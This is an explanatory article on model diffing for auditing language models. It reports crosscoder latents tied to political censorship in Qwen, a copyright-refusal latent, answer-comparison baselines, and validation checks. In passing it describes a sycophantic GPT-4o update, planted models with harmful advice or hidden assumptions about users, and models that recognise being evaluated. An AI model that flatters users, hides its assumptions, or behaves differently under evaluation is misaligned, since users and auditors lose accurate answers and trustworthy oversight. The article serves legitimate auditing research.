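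Qwen normally refuses to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. Adding the Party latent made it give the official line, while subtracting the latent made it give a more truthful account. Qwen also had narrower latents for Taiwan's sovereignty, the status of Hong Kong and the accusation that China's foreign lending is a "debt trap". Adding the copyright latent made GPT-OSS refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Subtracting it removed refusals, but the model mostly made up the protected text instead of reciting it. The latent therefore seems to control whether the model refuses, not whether it can access the material.

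The researchers steered with the Party and American latents on 30 prompts each and had Claude 4.1 Opus rate the answers. Each latent had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. The researchers also steered on prompts about other countries to test whether the latents represented propaganda or national pride in general. The answers still mentioned the Chinese Communist Party and the United States, so each latent seems specific to one country.

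Although the method is unsupervised, Jiralerspong and Bricken expected the political latents because of earlier work. They steered with latents from their shortlist of concerning ones and presented the clearest successes. Some latents that looked relevant, such as one in Qwen related to the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, had no consistent effect when steered. The copyright latent is a better example of discovery because the researchers had not known about that difference beforehand.

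The Party latent is the most robust finding. It appeared in all five runs on Llama and Qwen, and a standard crosscoder found a less exclusive version of it. The runs varied in random seed and in the share of the dictionary reserved for each model. The American latent appeared in four of the five runs, and the narrower Chinese ones in two or three. The second Party latent, found in the DeepSeek model, may not be independent confirmation, because that model started out as Qwen3-8B and may have inherited the latent.

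These results don't show how the models came to differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether developers trained the political behaviour deliberately or it arose from the training data.

### Comparing answers instead of activations

Anyone can discover Qwen's refusal to discuss Tiananmen by asking about it, which raises the question of how much diffing activations adds to carefully comparing answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two methods that use only the models' answers. They gave both models in each pair the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.

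In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. Software then groups similar differences, and a language model sums up each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A uses more tables". The other method passes both sets of answers through a third model, the "reader", which has an SAE attached. The latents whose frequency differs most between the two sets become hypotheses. These latents describe the text of the answers, not what the compared models computed while writing them, so the study doesn't show how either method compares with a crosscoder.

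Kempf and colleagues tested the hypotheses on 500 further prompts. For each pair of answers, a judge model decided whether the described behaviour was present and, if so, whether the hypothesis named the right model. With $n$ pairs, the two main measures are

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\text{pairs where the behaviour appears}}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs where the right model shows it more}}{\text{pairs where the behaviour appears}}$$

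Keeping accuracy and frequency separate matters because a rare but reliable difference can be more important than a common, vague one. In a planted model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis about harmful advice had 100% accuracy but only 3.4% frequency, or about 17 pairs in 500. Language models also rated how interesting and abstract each hypothesis was. A fifth measure, the *acceptance rate*, is the share of hypotheses that the judge accepted on the data that produced them.

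The two methods were about equally accurate, and their hypotheses were similar in frequency and interest. The simpler method gave more abstract descriptions and usually had a higher acceptance rate. Only the simpler method detected that the financial-advice model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

Both methods failed on a version of Gemma fine-tuned to silently assume that its user is a woman. The model's answers to these prompts never stated the assumption, so there was nothing to find in the text. A diff of activations might have found it, but the researchers did not try one.

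They also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a preview from September 2025. Both methods found that the preview used more tables and that the stable version was more conversational. Neither difference had been documented before. The simpler method described the preview as using tables to organise information, while the SAE-based method identified more vertical bars and hyphens. Counting confirmed the increase in tables, from 0.7% of the stable version's answers to 13.9% of the preview's. Equations also rose, from 5.2% to 11.1%. No finding about Claude, Llama or Qwen has been confirmed so simply, though formatting is also far easier to count than political bias or a suspicion of being tested.

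### Would a diff have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o?

Jiralerspong and Bricken suggested diffing the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 but didn't try it. A direct test would compare GPT-4o's activations before and after the update, which only OpenAI could do.

The Sonnet 4.5 audit gives some idea of what such a test might look like, since that model became less sycophantic during post-training. On prompts written to test for sycophancy, several latents for factual explanation rose, which is consistent with that change. But the latent with the second-largest rise was labelled "Helpful, accommodating assistant responses". A researcher with only the list of latents and no behavioural scores could have read that as a warning that sycophancy was increasing.

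The researchers also chose those prompts because they already had sycophancy in mind. On ordinary chat questions, changes in conversation format took up nearly all of the top ten. A diff of GPT-4o on general prompts might likewise have ranked the important latent further down the list. Comparing answers might work better, because a sycophantic model flatters people openly. But either test would count as evidence only if the analyst didn't know what had gone wrong and several harmless updates were mixed in.

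### Checks that don't need a known answer

Each way of checking a diff's findings catches a different mistake.

| Check | Mistake it can catch | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with the latent | A misleading label, or a latent with no effect | Whether the model relies on it in ordinary use |
| Steering the other model too | An effect that both models share | Whether a failure comes from a poor translation between models |
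| Counting the behaviour in both models' answers | An internal change that makes no visible difference, or one read the wrong way round | Behaviour that the prompts don't bring out |
| Steering with random latents | An effect that any disturbance would cause | Whether the latent mixes two concepts |
| Diffing on unrelated prompts | A general shift mistaken for a specific one | What the specific change means |
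| Diffing two identical models | Differences that the method creates by itself | Which real differences matter |
| Training the dictionary again | A finding that depends on the random seed | An error that every run repeats |

Counting how often a behaviour occurs is usually the most persuasive evidence, but it is less reliable when the model can tell it is being evaluated. For this reason, the Sonnet 4.5 researchers turned to steering, and the random latents were very important to their argument.

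Production diffs could also use a more demanding null comparison, because some latents will top the ranking even if nothing important has changed. Developers save many snapshots during training, so they could diff two neighbouring snapshots that behave alike and measure the largest changes in the latents. Two post-training runs that differ only in their random seed would give a similar baseline. If a latent rises no more than this between an early snapshot and the final model, it would be weak evidence of an important change, even if its label is suggestive.
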